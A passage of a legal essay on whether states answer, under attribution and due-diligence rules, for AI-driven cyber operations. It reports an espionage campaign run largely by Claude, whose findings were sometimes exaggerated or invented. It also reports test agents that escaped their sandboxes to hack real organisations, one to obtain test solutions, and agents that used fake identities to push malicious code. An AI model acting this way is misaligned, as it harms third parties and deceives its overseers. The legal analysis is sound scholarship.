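Most courts and scholars favour effective control, and the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland have endorsed it for cyber operations. Chen and colleagues think overall control could become a special rule for cyberspace if enough states acted on it and treated it as law, but that this has not happened yet. They also doubt it would help as much as its supporters hope, because the tribunal designed it for structured armed groups and a loose collective of hackers may not qualify. Under either test, a state can give hackers money, tools and shelter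 without becoming responsible for their attacks.

Zigane prefers overall control for military AI. She argues that opaque algorithms and weaker human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. This argument confuses the two connections. An opaque model makes it harder to explain why an agent chose the hospital, but not to prove that B's agency gave the group its orders. D could prove that with the same messages, payments or witnesses it would use if the group had no AI. The better reason for overall control is that governments can easily keep their support for hackers just short of effective control.

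### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

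The human operators kept the main decisions for themselves. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. The operators had to check Claude's claims carefully because it sometimes exaggerated or invented findings.

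So the figure of 80 to 90 percent measures labour and is little help in assigning responsibility. A person who selects a target and approves the break-in has committed the intrusion on any theory of attribution, even if software does nearly all the work. It would be different if the operators had given Claude a general goal and let it choose the victims, but Anthropic describes nothing like that.

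The connection between those people and the Chinese state is much less certain. Anthropic calls the group "Chinese state-sponsored", but it names no agency and does not explain how it reached that conclusion. The commission's articles have no "state-sponsored" category. If the operators were intelligence officers, Article 4 would make the whole campaign China's act without any test of control. If they were contractors, the injured states would need to show that China had given them public powers (Article 5), or that they acted on its instructions or under its direction or effective control (Article 8). If they were private hackers who received only money and encouragement, the campaign would not be China's act.

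Anthropic found that the operation was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term work. Both findings fit an intelligence service, but they could also fit a contractor, and criminals sell access to hacked networks too.

In other cases too, a developer's logs can show what the operators asked for and approved, but usually not who employed them or gave them their orders. This limits how far duties on developers can support a rule for states. A law requiring companies to keep and share their logs would mostly strengthen the evidence of what the operators did, which is already strong.

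### Companies that hack for Washington

China's alleged role in GTG-1002 is secret, but the United States has published a plan to use private hackers. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on 12 August, creates a programme that lets vetted American companies spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' computers. The companies sign contracts with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. A director from each department must review every proposed operation and give written approval and direction before a company acts. The directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

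These operations would almost certainly count as acts of the United States. The test under Article 5 is whether domestic law has given a company public powers. Chen and colleagues accept that an executive order or a contract can do this, and they would apply the article to a security company with a formal government mandate to neutralise foreign cyber threats. Under Article 8, written direction for each operation is about as clear an instruction as a state can give. Effective control requires the state to control the specific operation from beginning to end and to keep the power to stop it. The memorandum requires "complete oversight and control" of the companies' work, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* describes the operations as under the government's "direction, control, and authority".

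Officials probably chose this language for domestic reasons. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in the United States, and the memorandum cites the relevant statute and presents the companies' work as part of lawful federal operations. This wording helps protect a company from American prosecutors, but it would also help a foreign government prove that the company acted for the United States. Companies may want more protection. In CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding report persistent worries about legal liability, particularly where an operation causes unintended harm. They urge Congress to give participants a blanket liability shield for the first year.

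Articles 5 and 8 also lead to different results when an attack causes unintended harm. Suppose the directors approve an attack on a ransomware gang's server in D, and the company's software also disables a clinic that uses the same server. If the company was exercising public powers under Article 5, Article 7 makes the United States responsible for the harm to the clinic as well. If the company was only following instructions under Article 8, the United States could argue that its instructions did not cover the clinic. A court would probably find that the company was exercising public powers, because pursuing criminals is an ordinary function of government.

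The memorandum requires a company to stop, contain the damage and report if it discovers that an operation has exceeded its approved limits. This sensible rule resembles the recall duty that supporters of limits on states want for AI agents. But all the memorandum's examples of excess concern American persons or systems, not foreign ones such as a hospital.

The published text mentions automation only as a way to streamline the programme's administration. It does not mention AI agents or prohibit companies from using them, and the directors approve each operation as a whole, not step by step. A company could therefore run an autonomous cyber agent within an approved operation. If the company had also developed the agent, it would be acting for the deploying state, so a rule for states would cover the attack without any capability bar.

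The programme's definition of a criminal group creates a different problem. Officials must assume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows it is part of that government or works "wholly" under its direction. Shah and Harding point out that many groups fall somewhere in between, particularly in Russia, where governments fund some criminals, direct others and coerce others. A gang that sometimes takes orders from the Russian government would apparently be a permitted target.

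That presumption makes an operation easier to approve but harder to justify to other states. Countermeasures require a prior wrongful act by a state. If Washington treats the gang as private, it cannot easily justify breaking into servers in Russia as a response to hacking by the Russian state. It would need Russia's consent, or an argument that Russia had failed in some duty of its own.

### A British test reaches real people

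A person approves the attack in both the espionage campaign and the American programme. During a British test in July 2026, however, AI agents targeted real people whom no one had chosen or approved.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

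AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the agents did not escape from a closed environment. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and AISI had not thought it necessary to specifically forbid it. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to treat going beyond the exercise as the only way to succeed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the task could be solved as intended.

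Attribution doesn't depend on whether private companies built the models, just as it doesn't depend on who made a soldier's rifle. Under Article 4 a body can be a state organ whatever its function, so a safety institute qualifies just as an army does. The institute's staff were doing their official jobs when they started the agents. If Anthropic had run the same exercise in its own offices, the agents' conduct would have been the company's, not a state's.

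The remaining question is whether a state that starts an agent is responsible for a step that no official ordered, wanted or expected. Article 7 covers a similar case, in which people or bodies exceed their authority. Here the agents exceeded their authority but AISI's staff did not, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 7 still applies.

### Acts that nobody ordered

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from the fact that the commission's articles speak only of human conduct. From this she argues that some human act or omission must have helped cause the breach. She then looks for the relevant human in four situations:

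1. A person directly controls the system. That person's conduct is the basis for attribution.
2. The system acts by itself once someone has activated it, as some air defences do. An operator who has seconds to intervene has little real influence, so the relevant conduct is that of the officials who decided to deploy the system and set its limits.
3. The system recommends and a person decides. If the person cannot realistically assess the recommendation, the relevant conduct may again be that of the officials who adopted the system.
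4. A future system is so independent, perhaps even sentient, that no human conduct is closely enough connected with what it does.

For the last situation, Boutin suggests that lawyers could treat the system itself as acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, as Article 8 allows for private persons. But she thinks this would support the idea of machines as independent agents, and she would rather keep people responsible. She concludes that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility.

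The AISI agents fit Boutin's second situation best. Officials chose the task, the internet access and the filter settings, and AISI accepts that these choices to some degree enabled the behaviour. Under her approach, the 19 actions are therefore probably acts of the British state, even though nobody foresaw them.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reaches the same result with a shorter argument. She argues that attribution depends on whether a person performing a function of the state used the system, not on what caused the breach. An autonomous weapon is still a tool, so whatever it does in an attack is attributable to the state that launched the attack. Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer whose reports shaped the commission's rules, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality, and the commission's commentary also says that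 it does not rest on factual causation alone.

Gaeta also finds an inconsistency in Boutin's scheme, which treats a decision to deploy as a close enough cause when an operator has only seconds to intervene, but not when the operator cannot intervene at all. She adds that Boutin's suggested use of Article 7 would not work because that article does not apply to conduct attributed under Article 8.

Gaeta and Boutin disagree less than this exchange suggests. Gaeta treats Boutin's fourth situation as covering any weapon that works with no possibility of intervention, but Boutin was writing about speculative systems that may never exist. In *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rohit Gupta goes further and says that Boutin absolves the state in that situation. But Boutin offers a way to hold it responsible. Gupta agrees with Gaeta that causation is the wrong test.

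Gaeta has the better argument about current law, at least for agents that officials run. Her approach also has a practical advantage, because if attribution depended on tracing a breach to a human decision, a government could plead that its software was inexplicable, and that defence would be strongest for the least transparent systems. She calls it "a dangerous intellectual exercise" to doubt attribution because of the technology inside a weapon.

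Her comparison with a tool is less helpful when someone else takes control of the tool. Suppose hackers from state E take over B's agent halfway through an operation and turn it on the hospitals. B's officials launched the agent, but the hackers chose the target. Few lawyers would call a shooting the act of an army merely because the killer had stolen one of its rifles. An agent is easier to steal in mid-use than a rifle, and D may not be able to tell that E has taken it over.

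Marques's article on the International Law Blog about AI and causation offers a partial answer. He would hold a state responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deploying an AI tool. Attackers already know how to corrupt a model's data or mislead it, so a state that failed to guard against such methods could not claim they were unforeseeable. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. He gives the example of Stuxnet, a worm that reportedly targeted specific industrial equipment but spread much further. He considers that spread foreseeable because it is an inherent risk of that kind of weapon.

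Foreseeability would make the AISI incident harder to judge. AISI writes that it did not anticipate the extent and severity of the actions, but also that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. A second institute that ran the same test today could hardly call the result unforeseeable, since Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs. It seems odd, though, that the first incident might not be Britain's act while an identical second one would be. Foreseeability is more useful for deciding whether a state took enough care than whose act something was.

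Magdalena Pacholska suggests in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that if states ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, the law could regard those weapons as agents of the state and apply Article 4 to them as it does to organs. The commission's commentary often uses the phrase "organs or agents", and the International Court of Justice, in a 1949 opinion on the United Nations, defined an agent broadly as any person through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska thinks nothing in this reasoning rules out treating an object as an agent.

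She accepts that the commander's decision to field the weapon is already the state's act, so she does not need the proposal to make the state responsible. Her concern is fairness to the commander. She argues that if a weapon passes its legal review and then malfunctions in exactly the conditions the army tested it for, the commander should not have to face military justice so that the victims' government can establish a claim. She acknowledges that her proposal is not current law.

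Gupta objects that the articles refer to human beings throughout and that a useful purpose is not a legal basis. He also rejects Jaemin Lee's similar argument that a state could make an AI system an "organ" or "entity", in the commission's terms, by delegating authority to it. Gaeta's approach also removes much of the need for either idea. If attribution requires only that an official used the system in the course of state business, D need not accuse that official of wrongdoing.

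The organ proposal also raises the question of which software would count as an organ. Gaeta describes a 2013 paper in which A. Guarino suggested that states could mark their agents with mandatory signatures or watermarks in the code. That might work for a military that wanted others to recognise its agents, but an intelligence service would not mark agents it used in covert operations.

Most of these writers would hold B responsible if its own officers ran the agent that disabled the hospitals. The case is harder if B asks a private gang to break into a power company in D, and the gang's agent shuts down a hospital on the way. Under Gaeta's reasoning, the shutdown is the gang's act because the gang used the tool. That reasoning does not make the shutdown B's act, since B's instructions covered only the power company and Article 7 does not apply. D would need to show that B effectively controlled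 the operation in which the shutdown happened. The less predictable the agent is, the more often B will be able to say that the damage exceeded its request.

### An act of state may break no rule

Even if the 19 actions in July were British acts, Britain committed a wrong only if they also breached an obligation. Boutin notes that a state can breach an obligation without causing damage, so whether these failed attempts were a breach depends on what the obligation forbids.

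None of the main rules fits well. Trying to slip code into a software project is far from a use of force, and it is not unlawful intervention because it does not coerce another government. The attempt probably did not breach sovereignty even on the African Union's strict view, because anyone may propose a change to a public project, and the volunteer rejected this one, so the agent gained no access. AISI reports that some of the other actions had limited real effects, so a state that took the strict view might want to examine those. GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, which is a matter of contract.

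If the volunteer had accepted the code and it had spread to hospitals in other countries, attribution would have been the same, but several governments could have claimed a breach. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. A new red line could make the existence of a breach depend less on luck by forbidding states to let an agent attack outside systems, whether or not the attack succeeds.

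An unforeseen step can also raise a dispute about whether an honest mistake violates the laws of war. Pacholska imagines a military base whose defence system flags people approaching in the dark with machetes. Sentries confirm the threat and the commander orders fire, but the people are villagers running from an armed group. She thinks an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind does not violate the wartime rule against attacking civilians. She cites a commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia that looked for an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. Gaeta disagrees and thinks such mistakes do not excuse breaches of many of the rules on attack.

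B could use Pacholska's argument about the hospital, accepting that its agent's conduct was its own but saying that it had taken every reasonable precaution and made an honest mistake. The drafters of a red line could rule out this defence by prohibiting a result, such as disabling a hospital, without mentioning intention.

The drafters should also place the duty directly on the state. Gaeta points to the law of the sea, which obliges states to require the master of a ship to rescue people in distress. Some lawyers doubt that this applies to an autonomous ship, which has no master. A treaty that required governments to make their officers refrain from certain attacks could have the same problem once an agent chose the targets. A sentence such as "no state shall disable a hospital by means of an AI agent" would avoid it.

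### What would settle the question

Governments have already said that they remain responsible for military AI. In 2022 a UN expert group on autonomous weapons stated that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts, including those that involve such weapons. That is true, but it assumes that the weapon's conduct is an act of the state, which is the point in dispute. A clearer statement would be that a state is responsible for everything an agent does while the state's officials are running it, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Britain could say this about the July tests with little risk, since it probably broke no rule. If enough other governments made similar statements, they would be good evidence of customary law.

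A ruling from the International Court of Justice would carry more weight, but the court can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state that denies an operation is unlikely to do so. The UN General Assembly could instead request an advisory opinion, as it did on nuclear weapons. It could ask whether an autonomous system's conduct is attributable to a state whose organ deployed it, even if no person foresaw that conduct. A clear yes would end the practical dispute between Boutin and Gaeta and leave little reason to treat software as an organ.

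It would do less for cases involving proxies, which depend on the control test. A judgment that adopted overall control for cyber operations would probably change more outcomes than any ruling about AI. The court has chosen effective control twice, so a change seems unlikely unless states ask for one. States could also write their own rule by treaty, because Article 55 of the commission's articles lets special rules of international law take precedence. A red-line treaty could provide that a party which pays or equips a group to run an autonomous cyber agent is responsible for what the agent does during that operation. This would cover proxies' use of agents without changing the law on rebel armies in general, but it would also make some governments more reluctant to sign.

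The GTG-1002 case lacks ordinary evidence of state involvement, such as an employment record, an order to collect information from particular companies, or intercepted messages in which an official approved the targets. Any of these would help attribute the operation to China far more than another set of logs from Anthropic. If there were proof that the operators worked for a Chinese ministry, Article 4 would apply and the control tests would be irrelevant.

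The commission left evidence and the burden of proof out of its articles, and Chen and colleagues could not fully agree on the burden. The Chinese lawyers think the injured state should generally have to prove its case even in a direct dispute between two governments. The Europeans expect an accuser to substantiate its claim, but would apply a burden of proof in the strict sense only in courts and other third-party proceedings. The disagreement matters because an accusation over GTG-1002 would probably never reach a court. The accusing government would have to decide how much evidence to publish, and the best evidence of who gave the orders may come from its spying on China.

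## Whether a state already answers for AI companies on its territory

If state D cannot prove who ordered the attack on its hospitals, it may still have a claim against a state that could have prevented the attack. The claim would rest on due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm abroad. D would have to show that the government of state A or state C knew enough to act, was able to act, and did too little, but not that either state ran the agent.

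If home states already owe this duty for AI companies, a treaty clause requiring them to control developers would mostly make the duty more precise, and a government that refused to sign would still have the vaguer duty. If they don't already owe it, they will have no such duty until they agree to one. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice confirmed the duty for environmental harm, including harm to the climate. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers computer networks, and no international court has applied it in a case involving an AI company.

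### From a minefield to the climate

In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. The court based the duty to warn on considerations of humanity, on freedom of navigation, and on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

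According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), the judgment implies two conditions. The state must have known of the potential harm, and it must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing that harm through reasonable action. The court reasoned similarly about the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, holding Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy because Iran knew about the danger and could have acted.

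The Trail Smelter arbitration, unlike those cases, concerned a company. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada had damaged land in the United States, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause significant injury in another. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the two governments had agreed by treaty to let the arbitrators settle the dispute.

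In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina sued Uruguay over privately owned mills on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from significantly damaging another state's environment. The state must pass laws, enforce them with some vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators. A duty to notify is much easier to enforce than this duty to be careful. Argentina proved that Uruguay had failed to inform it properly before authorising the mills, but not that Uruguay had failed to control their pollution.

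In the climate proceedings, the court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another. Like the seabed judges in 2011, it described a duty to make an effort rather than to guarantee a result. A careful state takes precautionary measures where necessary, follows scientific information and international standards, assesses risks, and notifies and consults other states where appropriate. The court expects more from states with greater capabilities.

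The opinion also covers companies, as Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* explains. The court held that the Paris Agreement requires states to take measures that extend to private activities. Customary law also requires states to have rules that regulate private operators, and to monitor and enforce them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) notes that a state may therefore be responsible if it does not pass the laws needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction.

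Replacing "emissions" with "cyberattacks" would make this almost exactly the duty that supporters of home-state regulation want. But the opinion is advisory, and the court was interpreting environmental law. It called the climate standard "stringent" partly because science had indisputably established the risk. The evidence about escaping agents is much newer and comes mostly from the companies themselves. Emissions are also continuous and measurable, whereas an agent's escape may be a single, brief event at a laboratory that no official has visited.

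### What an injured state has to show

The cases and the writing on cyberspace suggest five elements. Lawyers dispute the details of every one.

| Element | What the injured state must show | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The activity took place on the other state's territory or under its control. | Whether regulating the company is enough if its computers are abroad |
| Knowledge | The government knew of the danger, or should have known. | How much a government must do to find out |
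| Seriousness | The harm was significant. | How significant, and whether lost data counts |
| Capacity | The government was able to prevent or reduce the harm. | How much less a poorer state may do |
| Reasonable steps | The government did less than a careful government would have done. | Whether it must regulate in advance or only respond to an attack it knows about |

Oyarzábal (2026) discusses several of these disagreements in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*. He is a member of the International Law Commission, which is now studying due diligence. He thinks a strictly territorial duty may fit cyberspace badly, and he argues that the "ought to have known" standard needs closer study because a state with better technology should know more.

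A claim based on *Corfu Channel* requires an act contrary to the injured state's rights. Only states can breach most rules of international law, so a private company's hacking does not obviously qualify. Lawyers usually address this by asking whether the act would have been unlawful if the home state had done it. Claims based on the pollution cases avoid the problem because they depend on the harm, but opponents can reply that nobody has agreed to treat hacking as a kind of pollution.

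### Whether the duty binds in cyberspace

One of the eleven voluntary UN norms of 2015 is that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with information technology. In 2021 a later expert group explained that a state should take appropriate, feasible and reasonably available steps to detect, investigate and deal with such an act if it knows of one or receives notice of one in good faith. The norm covers attacks that only pass through a state's territory, but UNIDIR points out that it does not require states to monitor everything on their networks.

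Governments disagree about whether there is also a binding rule. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand among the states that treat due diligence as a voluntary norm. Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and others consider it binding. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough practice and acceptance by states to support a general obligation. Even close allies disagree, as only Australia among the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership accepts a binding rule.

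Support for due diligence has grown in Europe. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* describes an EU declaration on international law in cyberspace that covers due diligence and has the backing of every member state. But the UN's position has not changed. Digital Watch reported that when the UN OEWG finished its work in July 2025, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others regretted that the text did not adequately reflect discussions of due diligence.

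Kenny (2023) makes the fullest case against a binding duty. He argues that due diligence is a standard of care attached to particular rules and cannot create obligations by itself. On his reading, Albania's duty came from the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross coastal waters, and Uruguay's came from a river treaty and environmental custom. He also cites the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, in which the court cautioned that it was not setting out general law for every duty to prevent certain acts. Anyone who claims that states have such a duty in cyberspace must therefore identify a rule that states have accepted there.

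Kenny finds the opposite. The 2021 experts, who came from 25 states including all five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed that the norm was voluntary. A parallel working group open to every UN member could not agree even on non-binding language about due diligence, so its chair moved that language to a separate summary. Many states defend their networks, but Kenny knows of none that does so because it believes due diligence requires it.

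Two of his opponents think this debate asks for too much. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) argue that states must already make their best efforts to prevent, stop and redress known or foreseeable cyber harms. They do not rely on one grand rule. Dias and Coco, in *Cyber due diligence in international law*, criticise the "all-or-nothing" view that states have no binding duties until they agree on a special one for cyberspace. They describe a "patchwork" of four sets of duties:

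1. Under *Corfu Channel*, states must not knowingly allow acts contrary to other states' rights.
2. States must prevent and redress significant harm across borders.
3. Human rights law requires states to protect people from abuses by others, including online.
4. Humanitarian law requires states to ensure respect for its rules in armed conflict, and to protect civilians against the effects of attacks.

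This patchwork of duties helps D less than it seems to. The humanitarian duties mostly matter in wartime, and some would bind D itself. A state's human rights duties normally protect people within its jurisdiction, and patients in D's hospitals are not within A's. This could change, since Oyarzábal notes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate businesses to prevent abuses abroad. For now, D would rely mainly on the *Corfu Channel* duty and the duty to prevent cross-border harm, the two that Kenny disputes most directly.

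Kenny's reading of *Corfu Channel* seems too narrow. The judges listed the obligation about territory separately from freedom of navigation and ascribed it to "every State", when they could have based the whole duty on the rights of ships. His argument about what states have accepted since is stronger. The 2021 experts did write that voluntary norms sit alongside existing law, so calling a norm "voluntary" does not cancel a legal duty that exists for other reasons. But if the group had believed in such a duty, it could easily have confirmed it, and it did not.

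*A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, also argues against a general duty. It attributes some of governments' recent support for one to academic initiatives. Kenny makes a similar point about the Oxford project, funded by Japan's government, that produced the patchwork. This is a fair warning against treating scholars' manuals as law, but it does not weaken the governments' own statements, because a government that adopts a scholar's view still holds that view.

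The duty is therefore easiest to enforce against states such as Norway and France, which could hardly deny a rule they have publicly accepted, and hardest to enforce against the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, moved to France

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. Agents left the test environment on 8 July and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. No one had told them to attack the company. According to OpenAI (2026), they were trying to get the solutions to their test.

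Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and its log of the agents' actions contains more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

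Both companies are American, so the intrusion itself gives no foreign government an obvious claim against the United States. Suppose instead that the agents had broken into a similar platform owned by a French company, with servers in France.

Jurisdiction would be the easiest element for France to establish. If OpenAI ran the test on computers in the United States, even a strictly territorial duty would apply. If the computers were elsewhere, France could use the broader wording of the pollution cases, which covers activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, since the American government plainly has authority over OpenAI.

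France would also say that the agents violated its rights under its strict view of sovereignty. A tribunal that took the British view would probably find no such breach, because the agents coerced nobody. The old dispute about quiet intrusions by spies would thus affect a claim about a company's accident.

The harm may not have been serious enough to support a claim. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. OpenAI later found that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Norway, which accepts a binding duty, requires "serious adverse consequences". The figure of 17,000 events measures the agents' activity, not the damage they did. France could argue that the risk was much greater than the result, because many developers download models from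 Hugging Face and a hidden change could have spread widely. That is a strong argument for regulating these tests but a weaker one for a claim. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the court held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs, and a tribunal might likewise require that serious harm occurred.

Knowledge is the biggest obstacle. Nothing on the public record suggests that the US government knew about the escape before 16 July. Hugging Face then reported to law enforcement that it had been attacked, but not that the attack came from another American company's test. The intrusion was over by then, so the United States had nothing left to stop under Norway's formulation, which concerns an operation that a state knows is being carried out from its territory.

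OpenAI had more warning than the government did:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems found | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents with internet access they were not supposed to have. | Tests continued. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity during a cyber test. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
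| 5 July | Responders found that an internal system used in the tests had been compromised. | OpenAI took that system offline and added safeguards, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity. | It investigated, and informed Hugging Face on 20 July. |

OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's, and Congress had passed no law requiring OpenAI to pass such warnings on. France would have to argue that the United States should have known. The United States would reply that even OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, which is quite a good reply for an intrusion that began in early July 2026.

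The United States could not argue that it was unable to act. Less than a month before the agents escaped, the Commerce Department had taken two Anthropic models off the market with one letter. The government might have needed a different legal power to stop a test inside a company, but a state cannot use gaps in its own legislation as an excuse under international law.

The remaining question is what a careful government would have done by July. The climate opinion suggests comparing a state's conduct with relevant rules and international standards. HSF Kramer, a law firm, points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the European Commission could not enforce the Act against them until 2 August. So in early July the strictest large regulator had barely started, and the United States could also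 point out that California already had a law on frontier developers.

Criminal law would not be enough. HSF Kramer's lawyers found it unclear how Britain's computer misuse offences would apply when an agent carries out an intrusion that its operator neither intended nor knew about. A government that wants to prevent accidents needs rules on how companies contain their agents, when they must stop a test and whom they must tell.

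France would therefore probably lose its claim, even if the tribunal accepted a binding duty in cyberspace. It could prove jurisdiction and capacity, but would have trouble with knowledge, seriousness and the standard of care.

### What a government learns by testing a model

A government that tests models before release might seem to have the knowledge France needs. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI cites the results as evidence that such models can increasingly sustain complex cyber operations over long periods. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit the model's first release, which suggests officials took its abilities seriously.

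But those tests measured the model's skill, and the threat to France came from a skilled model in a test environment it could leave. An official could know that GPT-5.6 Sol was good at hacking without knowing that OpenAI's environment was insecure. The official might not have heard of the research model. OpenAI reports that this model drove most of the intrusion and that the company never intended to release it, so a government that tests only products headed for market would have missed it.

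Knowledge does not pass automatically from one government to another. A British result puts the British government on notice, and it also puts the US government on notice if Britain shares it or OpenAI publishes it. US officials still have to recognise what the result implies about a laboratory they have never inspected.

A rule that depended on actual knowledge would also reward governments for not looking. The evaluators whom the SAFE AI draft would place inside companies could see warnings like the ones OpenAI had in June, which would make it much harder for the United States to claim ignorance. A government worried about foreign claims might therefore prefer to have no evaluators. The solution is to ask what the government should have known, as the CCDCOE guide does when it accepts "constructive" as well as actual knowledge. Under that test, a home state with the world's most capable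 developers cannot improve its legal position by closing its testing institute. The climate opinion leads to the same result because it treats risk assessment as part of due diligence.

This would not make a state responsible for everything an agent might do. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that international law "arguably" already requires states to guard against misuse and malfunction when they allow companies to develop AI agents on their territory. It adds that states usually answer for foreseeable harms, whereas an agent's actions may be unpredictable. But a government only needs to foresee that agents trained to break into networks may do so outside a test, not which company they will attack. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July made that risk foreseeable to every government.

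A tribunal would have to allow a state some time to react. Four days after the disclosure, Britain's testers began the exercise in which agents with open internet access targeted real people. If that specialist institute had not yet changed its practice, a tribunal could not reasonably expect a legislature to have changed the law. By December 2026, however, the American government has had more than four months to respond and several draft bills to consider, so France would have a much stronger case against it over a similar escape in 2027.

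### Three intrusions that went unnoticed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar escapes. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

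In one of the three intrusions, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, which the model then penetrated further. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic had told all three models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

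Anthropic identified the intrusions by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. If those two had been in France, the French government would have known of no attack to report to Washington, so Washington would have had no notice to act on. Washington could not have learned of the April intrusion from Anthropic, which did not know about it either.

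A duty triggered by notice from the victim is useless in such a case. The UN norm does not help much either, since it does not require a state to monitor all activity on its networks. That limit makes sense for millions of private users but less sense for a few companies that deliberately train and test hacking agents, because the government could require them to monitor their tests live and review the logs afterwards. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 runs within about a day, which suggests the burden is modest. The company lists better monitoring of test logs among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner.

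Responsibility could also be divided between states. If an American developer hired a testing firm in another country, both governments might have jurisdiction over part of the test, and each might assume the other was supervising it. A red-line clause could avoid this by requiring a state to regulate every test its developers commission.

### Responsibility for the omission

If France did prove a breach in a later case, the United States would be responsible for its own failure to supervise the company, while the intrusion would remain the company's act. On this theory, the failure is easy to attribute to the United States because the legislature and the regulators are organs of the state.

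The remedy is correspondingly smaller. France could demand that the United States introduce proper supervision, and could claim compensation for damage that better supervision would have prevented. That link is hard to prove. Serbia breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but the court awarded Bosnia no compensation for that failure because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the killings.

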